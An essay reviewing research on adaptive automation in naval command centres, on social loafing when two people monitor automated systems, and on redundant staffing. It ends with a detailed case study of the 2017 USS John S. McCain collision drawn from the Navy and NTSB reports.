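Each change in the division of work itself burdens the operator, as the Navy experiments on switching suggested. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, draws on a model by Neerincx in which workload depends on how much of the time a person is occupied, how complex the thinking is, and how often they switch between sets of tasks. Time occupied should stay below 70 to 80%. Switching adds to the load because reorienting takes time and effort.

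De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish switching between tasks, such as from classifying a ship to firing at one, from switching between ships within the same task. Switching tasks is probably harder. If so, a system that takes over ten of an operator's thirty ships should disrupt the operator less than one that takes over a whole task and later returns it.

A designer can also make the system check whether reassigning tasks is worth the effort. In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, Giele, Mioch and colleagues describe a model that considers both the person's workload and the effort of coordinating a new division of tasks. Such a system could keep a somewhat poor arrangement when changing it would take more effort than it saved.

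Letting operators choose when automation switches on doesn't remove the harm from switching. In another laboratory experiment, half of the participants could press a button for ten seconds of automation. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as someone in the first half, but couldn't control it. The people with the button did worse at one of their tasks, managing resources, and reported more workload. Deciding when to get help was an extra task for them. This result fits poorly with the preliminary Navy finding that switches did less harm when people chose them, and with the confidence that Sauer and colleagues found in operators who had control.

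Like Rouse, de Greef and Arciszewski doubted that an overloaded operator would ask for help. They thought it more feasible for a colleague to notice the overload and call for the change, though probably with supporting measurements. They did not pursue the idea, but it gives an added person the unusual role of judging whether the operator is overloaded or has drifted off, without taking over any of the work. That distinction is hard to make with automatic triggers.

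### A machine as a member of the crew

The Dutch naval design is the most developed version of the reply that automation can take over operators' side work and leave them the judgement. It comes from warship command centres, where the amount of side work is a known problem. As information increases, people there spend more of their time finding what is relevant and have less left to analyse it and decide.

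*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes a machine that acts as a "virtual team member". It continuously builds its own picture of what is around the ship, even when the operator is working on something else. The system stores this picture separately from the operator's and compares the two.

The basic unit in both pictures is the track, which represents one ship or aircraft that the sensors have found. For each track, somebody or something has to work out what type of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, how much of a threat it poses, and whether to use force against it. The machine can do any of these tasks at one of four levels of authority:

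- ADVICE: the operator does the task and can look up the machine's opinion with a click.
- CONSENT: the operator does the task, and the machine signals any difference between its view and the operator's.
- VETO: the machine does the task and tells the operator, who can intervene.
- SYSTEM: the machine does the task and takes over the responsibility for it.

Users set upper and lower limits on the machine's authority in advance, in what Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements. Within those limits, the system can take more authority through global or local aiding. Global aiding responds to a general overload. The machine takes over some of the tracks, starting with the work whose loss least harms the operator's situation awareness, and gives them back when the load drops. Local aiding responds to a single missed item, such as an approaching track that nobody has identified, whether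 or not the operator is overloaded.

The trigger for global aiding combines several signs. Two are a growing number of differences between the two pictures, which suggests that the operator's is out of date, and slower reactions when the machine points them out. De Greef and Arciszewski had found that neither was enough alone, because significant differences are rare and reaction times vary widely, so they added a forecast of workload based on the number of tracks and the number of difficult ones. They were wary of heart rate and similar measures, which lag behind the workload and can be high when someone is coping well through extra effort.

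### One aircraft, from first contact to the safety range

Suppose an aircraft comes within radar range during a busy watch. The system combines the sensor readings into a track and marks its identity as pending, because the operator hasn't looked at it yet. It has already classed the track as neutral, based on the aircraft's height, its speed and its keeping to an air lane. At this stage the classification is only a recommendation, which the operator checks and agrees with.

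Ten minutes later, the aircraft leaves the lane and starts to descend. The machine now classifies it as suspect, while the operator still has it marked as neutral. At the CONSENT level, the system signals the difference, and the operator looks again and decides how to classify the aircraft.

By now there are twenty more contacts. The operator is responding to signals more slowly and the two pictures increasingly differ, so global aiding begins and the machine takes over identifying some of the tracks. If the design works as intended, these are the ferries and scheduled flights, and the operator keeps the descending aircraft and has more time to think about it.

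This much fits the reply very well. The operator has much less work but still makes almost all the judgements. Moving tracks rather than whole tasks to the automation should also limit the disruption from switching, because the operator is still identifying contacts, only fewer of them.

But if the operator still hasn't identified the aircraft when it crosses a set distance from the ship, called the identification safety range, local aiding takes over that one track. The system is then making the hardest decision of the watch rather than doing side work, and it does so when a mistake would do the most harm, as the objection predicts.

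De Greef and Arciszewski list several reasons why an operator might not have acted by then. The operator may be distracted, may be focused on something else, or may have dismissed the track as unimportant. The operator may also be postponing a decision with far-reaching consequences. An officer who hesitates over a possible airliner may be using the judgement that the design was supposed to protect. A trigger based on distance responds to careful and distracted officers in the same way.

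The harm is probably limited for identification, since the officer can correct a label. The same mechanism also covers hostile missiles that the crew has not engaged by a certain range. When a missile is seconds away, there may be no time for anyone to judge, and Bainbridge accepted automatic responses in such cases, but slower and less certain cases are more difficult.

Here the design relies on working agreements for protection. Officers could decide, for example, that the machine may identify any track but may never fire at an aircraft without an order. This keeps a human decision in the process, but the officers make it before the watch, when they know nothing about the particular aircraft. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they have causal power over the outcome without epistemic access to the situation.

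### Trials with naval officers

De Greef and Arciszewski tested the design with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each worked alone at a simulated command workstation with four touch screens, in scenarios lasting about 20 minutes. They had to identify everything around the ship, defend it, steer it and direct a helicopter. Some scenarios involved conventional air and sea warfare. In others, participants searched for smugglers among civilian traffic and faced a possible terrorist attack.

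The participants performed clearly better in the adaptive mode than without it, and reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* describes what appears to be the same trial. It reports a 60% overall gain in efficiency, a 65% gain in the more complicated scenarios against irregular opponents, and no negative side effects. The absence of reported side effects is encouraging because the participants were experienced officers in a realistic setting, but a trial with eight people could only have found large ones.

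In the runs without adaptive automation, the officers and assistants fell further behind in the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks. They had more contacts still waiting for a first look, reacted more slowly to the machine's signals, and left more signals unanswered. Yet they rated their workload no higher. One of them said afterwards that he should have rated it at the maximum for much of the time, because he hadn't got all the work done.

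De Greef and Arciszewski explain this by saying that the participants kept their effort at a comfortable level by doing less of the job. They watched a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk from everything outside it. Pacing themselves this way is sensible because naval watches last eight hours, but operators who do so may not notice or report that the job has become more than they can handle.

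This weakens the case for letting operators decide when they need help. The people in the 2011 noise experiment could feel the noise and chose more automation. An officer who has stopped watching the outer half of the map without realizing it feels fine and has no reason to ask for help. De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that a system should never rely only on operators' reports or other signs of strain, and should also measure performance. But Sauer and colleagues' results suggest that measuring performance can itself put stress on the operator. A combined trigger that includes a workload forecast is one way to reduce this conflict, because the system can offer help as traffic builds up, before anyone has failed. Whether that would be less stressful is not yet known.

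In the harder scenarios, the warfare officers left more of the machine's signals waiting than the assistants did. Assistants are trained to build a complete picture of the sea around the ship, while warfare officers are trained to deal with contacts that could be dangerous. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers concentrated on the difficult tracks and left the easy ones for the assistant, as they would on a real ship. But in these trials everyone worked alone, with no assistant to handle the easy tracks.

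### No one added a person

On a real ship, then, a second person already does much of what global aiding does. The obvious comparison is between a warfare officer with an assistant and one with adaptive automation, but these trials compared lone officers with and without the automation.

The other experiments also lack a comparison with adding a second operator. Sauer and colleagues compared ways of controlling automation, Taylor compared two aids, and the vehicle experiment compared adaptive automation with a fixed version and with none. These comparisons can show that one kind of automation is better than another, or better than leaving one person to work without it, but not that it is better than a second operator.

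Reviews that pool such studies can't fill the gap. The benefits in Johnson's meta-analysis are consistent with the results here, but they are benefits over other automation and don't show that adaptive automation is better than more staff. There is also little evidence from ships. Of the 14 papers that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed, six were about cars, five about aerospace and only one about the maritime sector.

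The omission is odd, because designers often describe adaptive automation as a kind of colleague. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built a system for military helicopters that behaves "like an additional, artificial crew member" and adjusts its help to the crew's workload and to their current and upcoming tasks. The Dutch system is also a virtual team member. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* gives staff cuts as one cause of the heavy workload that adaptive automation is meant to relieve. In that setting, the navy has already chosen automation over more people before an emergency begins, and the automation has to make up for the people who are no longer there.

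Adaptive automation and extra operators can be combined. *Combining adaptive automation and adaptive teams in a naval command centre* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2008) considers using both. A fair test of the two remedies would still need a condition with a second trained person, who shares the tracks but takes time to brief and sometimes gets in the way.

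## A second person monitoring the same automation

Psychologists have run part of the comparison missing from the adaptive automation experiments. They had people monitor an automated process either alone or with a partner, and compared how much each arrangement caught. Adding a partner helped much less than simple arithmetic predicts, and in several experiments the researchers detected no benefit. This seems to be mainly because people check less when they know someone else is checking too. Much of the benefit returns when people expect someone to look at their individual results.

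### The arithmetic of two checkers

Engineers often install two of a part so that one can do the job if the other breaks. The same reasoning makes a second person monitoring the automation look attractive. If two people each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same failure only one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). In general, if each misses a share *m* of the failures and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses *m*².

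This holds only if the two checkers are independent, and people who share a control room rarely are. The same thing may mislead both. If each checker misses one failure in ten, and half of those misses occur because a faulty display hides the failure from everyone, together they will miss about five in a hundred. If they were independent, they would miss one in a hundred. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives a mechanical example. The DC-10 airliner's three redundant hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them all.

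People also differ from hydraulic lines because they know about each other and may relax as a result. If each partner relaxes enough to miss 32% of failures, then by the formula the pair misses about 10% (0.32 × 0.32), which is no better than one careful person who misses 10% alone. If they relax less than that, the pair still does better than one careful person, but by less than the one-in-a-hundred figure suggests.

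### Why people relax

Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* describes the best-known demonstration of social loafing, in which blindfolded people pulled on a rope while others behind them only made the noises of pulling. People who thought they had one partner pulled with about 90% of the force they used alone, and those who thought they were in a group of six pulled with 85%. Poor coordination can't explain the drop, because nobody else was pulling.

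Karau and Williams proposed in 1993 that loafing occurs because people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the result. They predicted more loafing when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner is good at the job, and when both partners do the same thing. Monitoring reliable automation with a competent colleague often meets all three conditions.

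Working alongside others can also make people try harder. In a 1920 experiment by Allport, 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. Psychologists call this social facilitation, and it occurs mostly on simple or well-practised tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a second monitor makes the first more or less careful.

### Thirty-six people and a chemical plant

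*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) studied the effect of having a second person monitor the same automation, using 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room. Each participant had three jobs at once: doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opening and closing valves in the right sequence to change the coolant, and monitoring an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

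For each chamber, the automation displayed a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it intended to take. The participant could check the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. If they clicked on nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed. There were 144 chambers in about 48 minutes.

Some participants did all three jobs alone. The others did the arithmetic and coolant jobs alone but shared the monitoring with a partner at the next desk. The researchers told the partners that only the team's result counted, and that a fault found by one would count for both. Partitions kept the partners from seeing each other's screens, and the researchers asked them not to talk, so each knew the other was there but couldn't influence the other's diagnoses.

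The table shows how many chambers people checked fully, by opening both readings. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| | Fully checked, of 144 | Not fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | about 32 |
| Each member of a pair | 84.56 | about 59 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125.00 | 19 |
| Two independent people, each at the solo rate | about 137 | about 7 |

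People working alone skipped 22% of the 144 chambers, or about 32. If two people each skipped 22% independently, both would miss the same chamber about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), or about 7 chambers. A partner should therefore have added about 25 checks, but the real pairs made only about 13 more than a person alone, roughly half the expected gain.

Even the remaining half could be due to chance, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The reported test also seems to treat each pair as two data points, which would make the pairs' lead look more certain than it was. Pairs may still be better than individuals, since an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a moderate advantage.

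The pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes. Then people working alone began to check slightly more and those with partners slightly less, and the pairs' lead almost vanished for most of the remaining session. It is hard to say what would have happened over a full shift.

### Less effort, or effort spent elsewhere?

Checks were missing because people checked less, not because partners happened to skip the same chambers. Two people checking independently at the paired participants' lower rate would have covered about 119 chambers between them, and the real pairs covered slightly more.

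Cymek and colleagues interpret this as social loafing. But the paired participants reported feeling as motivated and as responsible for the result as those working alone, so if they were loafing, they either didn't notice or didn't admit it. A supervisor would probably have learned little by asking them whether they were still paying attention.

They may also have spent the time on their other two jobs, for which nobody else was responsible. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on those jobs but did not report it in this paper. If the paired participants did them better, having a partner had freed them to do other work instead of adding a second check. An overloaded operator might welcome that, but the automation would still be checked less often than a manager who assigned two people to it would assume.

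The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked it, not whether they would catch its mistakes. Two earlier studies (Domeinski et al., 2007; Manzey et al., 2013) found that paired participants checked less and were also at greater risk of missing failures. But people working alone in those studies did so well that pairs had little room to do better.

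### When someone will see your own results

Cymek then tested how well people caught failures and whether expecting individual feedback would help. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people again monitored automation alone or with a partner. Some paired participants expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, while the rest knew only that the researchers would evaluate the team.

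People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and their combined results were better than one person's.

This is the strongest evidence here that loss of motivation causes much of the problem. Both groups had a partner and a shared task, and the promise of feedback made the difference before anyone had received any. The same number of staff can therefore provide either a real second check or almost none, depending on how their manager evaluates them.

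An older study by Conte and Jacobs, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), points the same way. They studied people doing routine error-checking at different positions in a redundant system. They found that such a system can either sharpen or obscure a person's sense of accountability, and that accountability can increase both the accuracy of the checking and the time spent on it.

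It may be harder to get this effect with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Perhaps professionals who already expect scrutiny benefit less from being told to expect more.

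Managers also need something to measure before they can give individual feedback. A laboratory can produce several failures in an hour, but a real plant may go months without one. Managers could count checks, or insert artificial failures and see who reports them. Counting checks is easier, but it has a weakness when one person checks after another.

### Checking work that someone has already checked

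In many workplaces, the second person receives the first person's finished work instead of monitoring at the same time. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with two people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person checked less and less often when they saw that the first made almost no errors, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

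People put less effort into checking work that is nearly always right, which is sensible in a way but also leads them to neglect reliable automation. A second checker can become complacent about a colleague in the same way.

A later experiment at the same Berlin university used a robot as the first inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five.

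People working alone found 4.2 of these five defects on average, and people checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of every board, took their time, and said they had tried hard. The researchers think that those with the robot still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. A manager who counted checks would have found nothing wrong. Feedback probably has to cover what people catch, which is again difficult when failures are rare.

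Loafing reduced the benefit of combining a person and a machine, but the second check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the person found about three of the other five, so together they missed fewer than two. If the five defects the robot missed were typical, someone working alone would have missed about 15 of the 96.

One remedy is to hide the first person's answer from the second, so that each has to work it out. Human Reliability's summary of health care research calls this independent checking, as opposed to primed checking. It also reports that a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking medication leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Hospitals often assume that double-checking reduces errors. The EU's AI Act requires two people to separately verify some biometric identifications.

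Blind checks address shared mistakes but not necessarily loafing. The partners in the 2016 experiment checked less even though they couldn't see each other's answers. A designer who wants the full benefit of a second person would therefore probably need both remedies.

### Crews with an unreliable assistant

An experiment from the United States comes closer to a real crew, because the two people had partly different jobs. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulation. An automated assistant announced events and told participants how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that it might make such errors and that their gauges and map were always right.

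In each pair, the student acting as pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same finding in 2000. Telling people they must verify the assistant's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students whose training covered these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

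Nobody measured how much each crew member was monitoring, so it isn't clear that loafing caused this result. The co-pilots may have been too busy multiplying numbers. They may also have spotted problems but spoken up too late or not at all, since only the pilot could press the buttons. Any of these could happen in a real cockpit. A companion study at NASA found the same kinds of error in crews of professional pilots, but it included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

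In another experiment in Skitka's report, eighty students did the same tasks alone, half of them with the assistant and half without. Of the six events the assistant failed to announce, students with it missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Removing the assistant reduced misses on these events, which adding a second person had failed to do. This fits the engine-monitoring experiments, where a period of manual control restored people's attention.

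However, removing the assistant permanently would have been a mistake. Students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and about 84 without it. Its help on the many events it got right outweighed its harm on the few it missed, unless those few are the ones that cause accidents.

### How many people are too many

A second person can add little, and more people might even make things worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why this might happen if American nuclear sites added guards, as many demanded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act, which is a form of social loafing. And people who feel safer may take more risks, like drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

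Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a published reply to Sagan, sets out the assumptions behind Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60% effective, and the chance that at least one does the job is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. With six guards, the effectiveness of each guard, and of the whole force, is zero.

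Bunn pointed out that the collapse depends on each new guard subtracting a fixed amount from the others' effectiveness. The outcome is very different if each new guard instead reduces that effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current value. The table shows the results for all three versions.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
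| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in all three versions, but they differ on almost everything beyond that. Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that the guards become useless. But he stresses that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is.

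The chemical plant experiment provides one such figure, though for checking rather than guarding. Having a partner lowered each person's checking rate from 78% to 59%, a 19-point drop that is larger than Sagan assumed. His pessimism about adding a second person therefore looks reasonable, at least where nobody receives individual feedback. It is unknown whether a third or fourth person would cause further drops of the same size.

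Bunn also gave reasons why adding people might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with something critical. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports that Apostolakis questioned the whole comparison with redundant parts, because a single guard can't necessarily do the whole force's job. Ten guards who fight together pool their capacity, so the formula for duplicates doesn't describe them.

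In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of Sagan's argument, the danger of recruiting a traitor could make security decline as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made that danger worse, but did not cause the decline. A newcomer who helps monitor a process may do the wrong thing even with good intentions, but in most control rooms this is less of a danger than people who stop looking.

### Tired partners

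Bunn warns that if managers put more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, the guards will be tired. Interviews suggested that this was happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. The same warning applies to any workplace that needs more people quickly.

Tiredness may make loafing worse. In *Social loafing under fatigue* (1998), Hoeksema-van Orden, Gaillard and Buunk kept 64 male students working almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. Performance fell over time, and more so among students working as a group than among those working individually. In a second experiment, everyone worked in groups, and performance fell less when the researchers made each person's results public than when they announced only the group's.

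*Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making* reported the opposite. In the study, 16 teams of four worked on a simulated military surveillance task. Three members judged how threatening each contact was and sent their judgments to a leader, who decided for the team. Sleep loss made the teams slower and less accurate, but it harmed their performance less than that of people doing the task individually. The researchers called this a motivational gain. One possible reason is that the leader was waiting for a separate judgment from each member, so nobody could go unnoticed.

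PsyPost's *Working together can help battle effects of fatigue* describes a similar result with 171 British army officer cadets. Exhausted cadets did significantly worse on maths problems than rested ones when they worked alone, but exhausted teams of four did as well as rested teams. A team working on a maths problem can discuss it and recognise a good answer when one member finds it, but two people monitoring automation have nothing to discuss if they both miss a signal.

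Fatigue is also only one kind of stress, and it sets in slowly. None of these experiments tested two people monitoring the same automation during an emergency. If Karau and Williams are right, people should loaf less in an emergency, because the result matters and each person can see that their effort counts. Loafing should be worst in the quiet hours beforehand. A second monitor may therefore be fully alert during the emergency but have stopped watching some time before it, and so know no more than the first about how it began.

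### Splitting the work instead of duplicating it

Unlike paired students, professional crews have trained together and know what to expect of each other, and their own lives may depend on the result. These differences are a reason not to apply the Berlin figures directly to a cockpit or control room. Monitoring by professional crews can still fail, however. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed airline crews and concluded in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume.

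Crews also divide much of their work, as the Dutch warfare officers and their assistants did. Loafing is less likely when each person is solely responsible for part of the job, because they have no partner to leave it to. Some organisations go further and give the second person a separate role, such as an adviser in a nuclear control room who doesn't operate the controls.

Szalma and Teo's number-monitoring experiment shows how much it can matter whether two people divide the positions or both watch all of them. One student watching eight fast positions caught 28% of signals. Splitting the positions between two students would raise that to about 63%, without either checking the other's work. If both watched all eight, they would together catch only about 48% (1 − 0.72²), even if they were independent and neither loafed. Having both watch everything makes more sense when the task is easy.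 At the slowest rate with a single position, there was nothing useful to divide, and one student already caught 95% of signals. An independent second student would in theory reduce the misses to one signal in 400.

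## USS John S. McCain: a helmsman given help minutes before a collision

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that one sailor was struggling to steer the ship and control its speed at the same time, so he ordered the jobs split between two people. About five minutes later the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died in the collision.

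None of the experiments so far added a person once the strain had begun. On the John S. McCain someone did, and investigators could follow the result almost second by second. The two official accounts are the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, from October 2017, and *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

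### The bridge at 5:19

More than 200 vessels pass through the strait each day. The moon had set, and sunrise was more than an hour and a half away. The ship's steering was on automatic control until 4:36, when Sanchez had the crew switch it to a mode called backup manual, and a helmsman steered by hand.

The helmsman had joined the Navy in February and had qualified for this job seven weeks earlier, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of both reports. He was also working the throttles for the ship's two propellers. Turning to avoid other traffic had put the ship behind schedule, so the navigator recommended going faster. By 5:14 the ordered speed was 20 knots, and the ship was overtaking other vessels, one of them only 600 yards away. Because of a current, the helmsman needed 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder just to stay on course.

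At about 5:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was having difficulty. The helmsman had been handling both the steering and the throttles, and two people were now to share the work. In the US Navy's account, he was to keep the steering while a sailor in the next seat, called the lee helm, took the throttles. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, says instead that the helmsman, who had been about to go to breakfast, moved to the throttles and another sailor took the steering.

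### From the order to the collision

The crew used touch screens to transfer control between stations. In the computer-assisted modes, people at two stations had to act before the steering was transferred. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without the other's agreement. Someone who meant to transfer the throttles to the lee helm transferred the steering as well. As Soule notes, it is unclear who did this, because both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch said they had been transferring the throttles.

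The times below come from the US Navy's timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm took control of the steering. The rudders moved to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The tanker Alnic MC was about 580 yards away. The crew called people to after steering, an emergency station. |
| 5:22:05 | Sanchez ordered a speed of 10 knots. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, so the ship turned left faster. |
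| 5:22:45 | The executive officer, who was second in command, noticed that the ship was slowing less than expected. Sanchez ordered 5 knots. |
| 5:23:01 | After steering took control. |
| 5:23:16 | The helm took control back. |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matched the two throttles. |
| 5:23:27 | After steering took control again, the fifth transfer of steering. |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker's bow struck the destroyer's left side. |

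The helmsman's controls had no effect because the steering was assigned to the station beside his. Nobody on the bridge realised this, so they responded as if the steering had failed, when it was still working.

A red override button would have returned the steering to the helm, but the helmsman thought it would send control to after steering. The emergency procedure included pressing the button. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safe navigation, skipped that step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode, but the accidental transfer had put it into a computer-assisted mode. The NTSB found that pressing the button would probably have avoided the collision, one of 27 findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

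Neither the McCain's crew nor the tanker's warned the other ship by radio or whistle. The impact tore a hole 28 feet across. All ten sailors who died were in a sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded in less than a minute. Another 48 were injured.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures on the bridge. It also listed three contributing factors: the bridge team lost situation awareness, didn't follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, and was using backup manual mode.

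The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The two throttles can be "ganged", or linked, so that one movement changes both propellers' speed. They had come unlinked during the transfer, and the lee helmsman moved only one. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's explanation that operators can miss such a mismatch when they can't feel a mechanical control and see its position. But the screen doesn't fully explain why the crew missed it. On a similar destroyer, investigators could read the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet on the McCain the mismatch lasted more than a minute and nobody noticed it.

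Steering in backup manual mode was common, although written guidance called for a computer-assisted mode. Sanchez told investigators that he thought it gave a more direct link than the computer-assisted mode, and that other captains preferred it too. Using backup manual mode removed a safeguard that required two people to agree to a transfer.

The crew was poorly trained in the skill the order required. The ship's written procedures didn't explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, and sailors could qualify without showing that they could do it. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had different controls. Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) adds that the junior officer of the deck also came from the Antietam. Sanchez signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card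 on the day he arrived. Even the most senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer the steering.

Professional Mariner reports that the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and that the lee helmsman said he hadn't slept at all that night. The person who was supposed to help the helmsman was therefore one of the most tired people on the bridge.

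For narrow channels, the Navy uses a larger team with specialised ship-handling qualifications, called the Sea and Anchor Detail. Sanchez scheduled it for 6:00, forty minutes after the ship entered the channel, although his executive officer, navigator and operations officer had recommended having it in place earlier. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that he wanted to let the crew rest longer. Nobody had discussed splitting the helm at the navigation briefing the previous afternoon. The officer of the deck and the conning officer, who gave the steering orders, hadn't attended that briefing.

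### The price of the handover

Sanchez rightly saw that the helmsman had two jobs and couldn't do both well, and dividing them is a sensible remedy for overload. But a second sailor could help only once he had the throttles and everyone knew who controlled what. The crew first had to work a confusing screen, announce the change, and check that it had worked. According to the US Navy, Sanchez ordered the change without clear notification. The NTSB found that nobody was monitoring how the lee helmsman responded to orders.

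Before the order, an inexperienced helmsman was struggling, but the ship was on course. From the order until moments before the collision, four different sailors worked the controls at the console. The confusion spread beyond them. Naval Safety Command describes a bridge team so absorbed in events inside the ship that it lost track of the vessels around it.

The call to after steering brought in more help, with similar results. The first sailor got there in less than a minute. But the helmsman at that station took control without checking the rudder setting on his console, so he didn't know it was 33 degrees left. The rudders swung towards the tanker.

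The accident supports the narrow lesson that a second person adds capacity only after a handover, which takes attention an overloaded team doesn't have. It doesn't favor automation over people. If Sanchez had given the throttles or the steering to an automatic system at 5:19, the crew would have had to make that change on the same screen, and switching work between people and machines has its own drawbacks.

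Slowing down first might have been better than either remedy. The ship was hurrying to make up lost time, and at a lower speed everyone would have had more time to correct a mistake. The order to slow down came only after steering had been transferred, and because the throttles were unlinked, it made the ship turn more sharply.

### Would a better screen or earlier help have been enough?

The investigators' findings largely support the view that the accident was a failure of design and training, and that handovers as such had little to do with it. With mechanical throttles and a practised crew, the transfer might have taken a few seconds, and someone would probably have spotted an error at once. We therefore can't judge from this accident how much a handover disrupts a well-prepared team.

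The timing would still matter with better equipment. The NTSB's press release on the accident, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), treats changing critical controls so close to other vessels as a risk in itself. Soule goes further and calls Sanchez's decision the event that triggered the collision, though not its cause. Good design and training make a handover easier because people have done much of the work beforehand. On the McCain that work had not been done, and by 5:19 it was too late to do it.

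A second person posted earlier would probably have helped. The US Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if the Sea and Anchor Detail had been in place well before the ship entered the traffic lanes. A master helmsman and a qualified lee helmsman could then have been at the console. The Navy's judgement was made in hindsight, but it is convincing because the two could have divided the controls in open water, with time to notice and correct a mistake.

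The Navy also criticised the plan to bring in the larger team at 6:00. The change would have replaced everyone in a key position during heavy traffic, half an hour before the ship was due to pick up a harbour pilot. Even a better-qualified team would have faced the same problem as the lee helmsman if it had arrived at the wrong moment.

The argument for adding operators therefore still holds after this case, as long as they are in place before the strain begins. A crew can arrange that when it can predict the strain, as it can before entering the Singapore Strait, but doing so is much harder when a pump fails without warning.

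The bridge was not short of people, with fourteen present, including the captain and the executive officer. Some may have checked less because so many others were there, but the investigators didn't test for this effect, known as social loafing. According to the record, senior officers didn't question the helmsman's report that he had lost steering. The executive officer helped by noticing that the ship wasn't slowing properly, but this was a symptom rather than the cause, and the lee helmsman took almost 40 more seconds to match the throttles.

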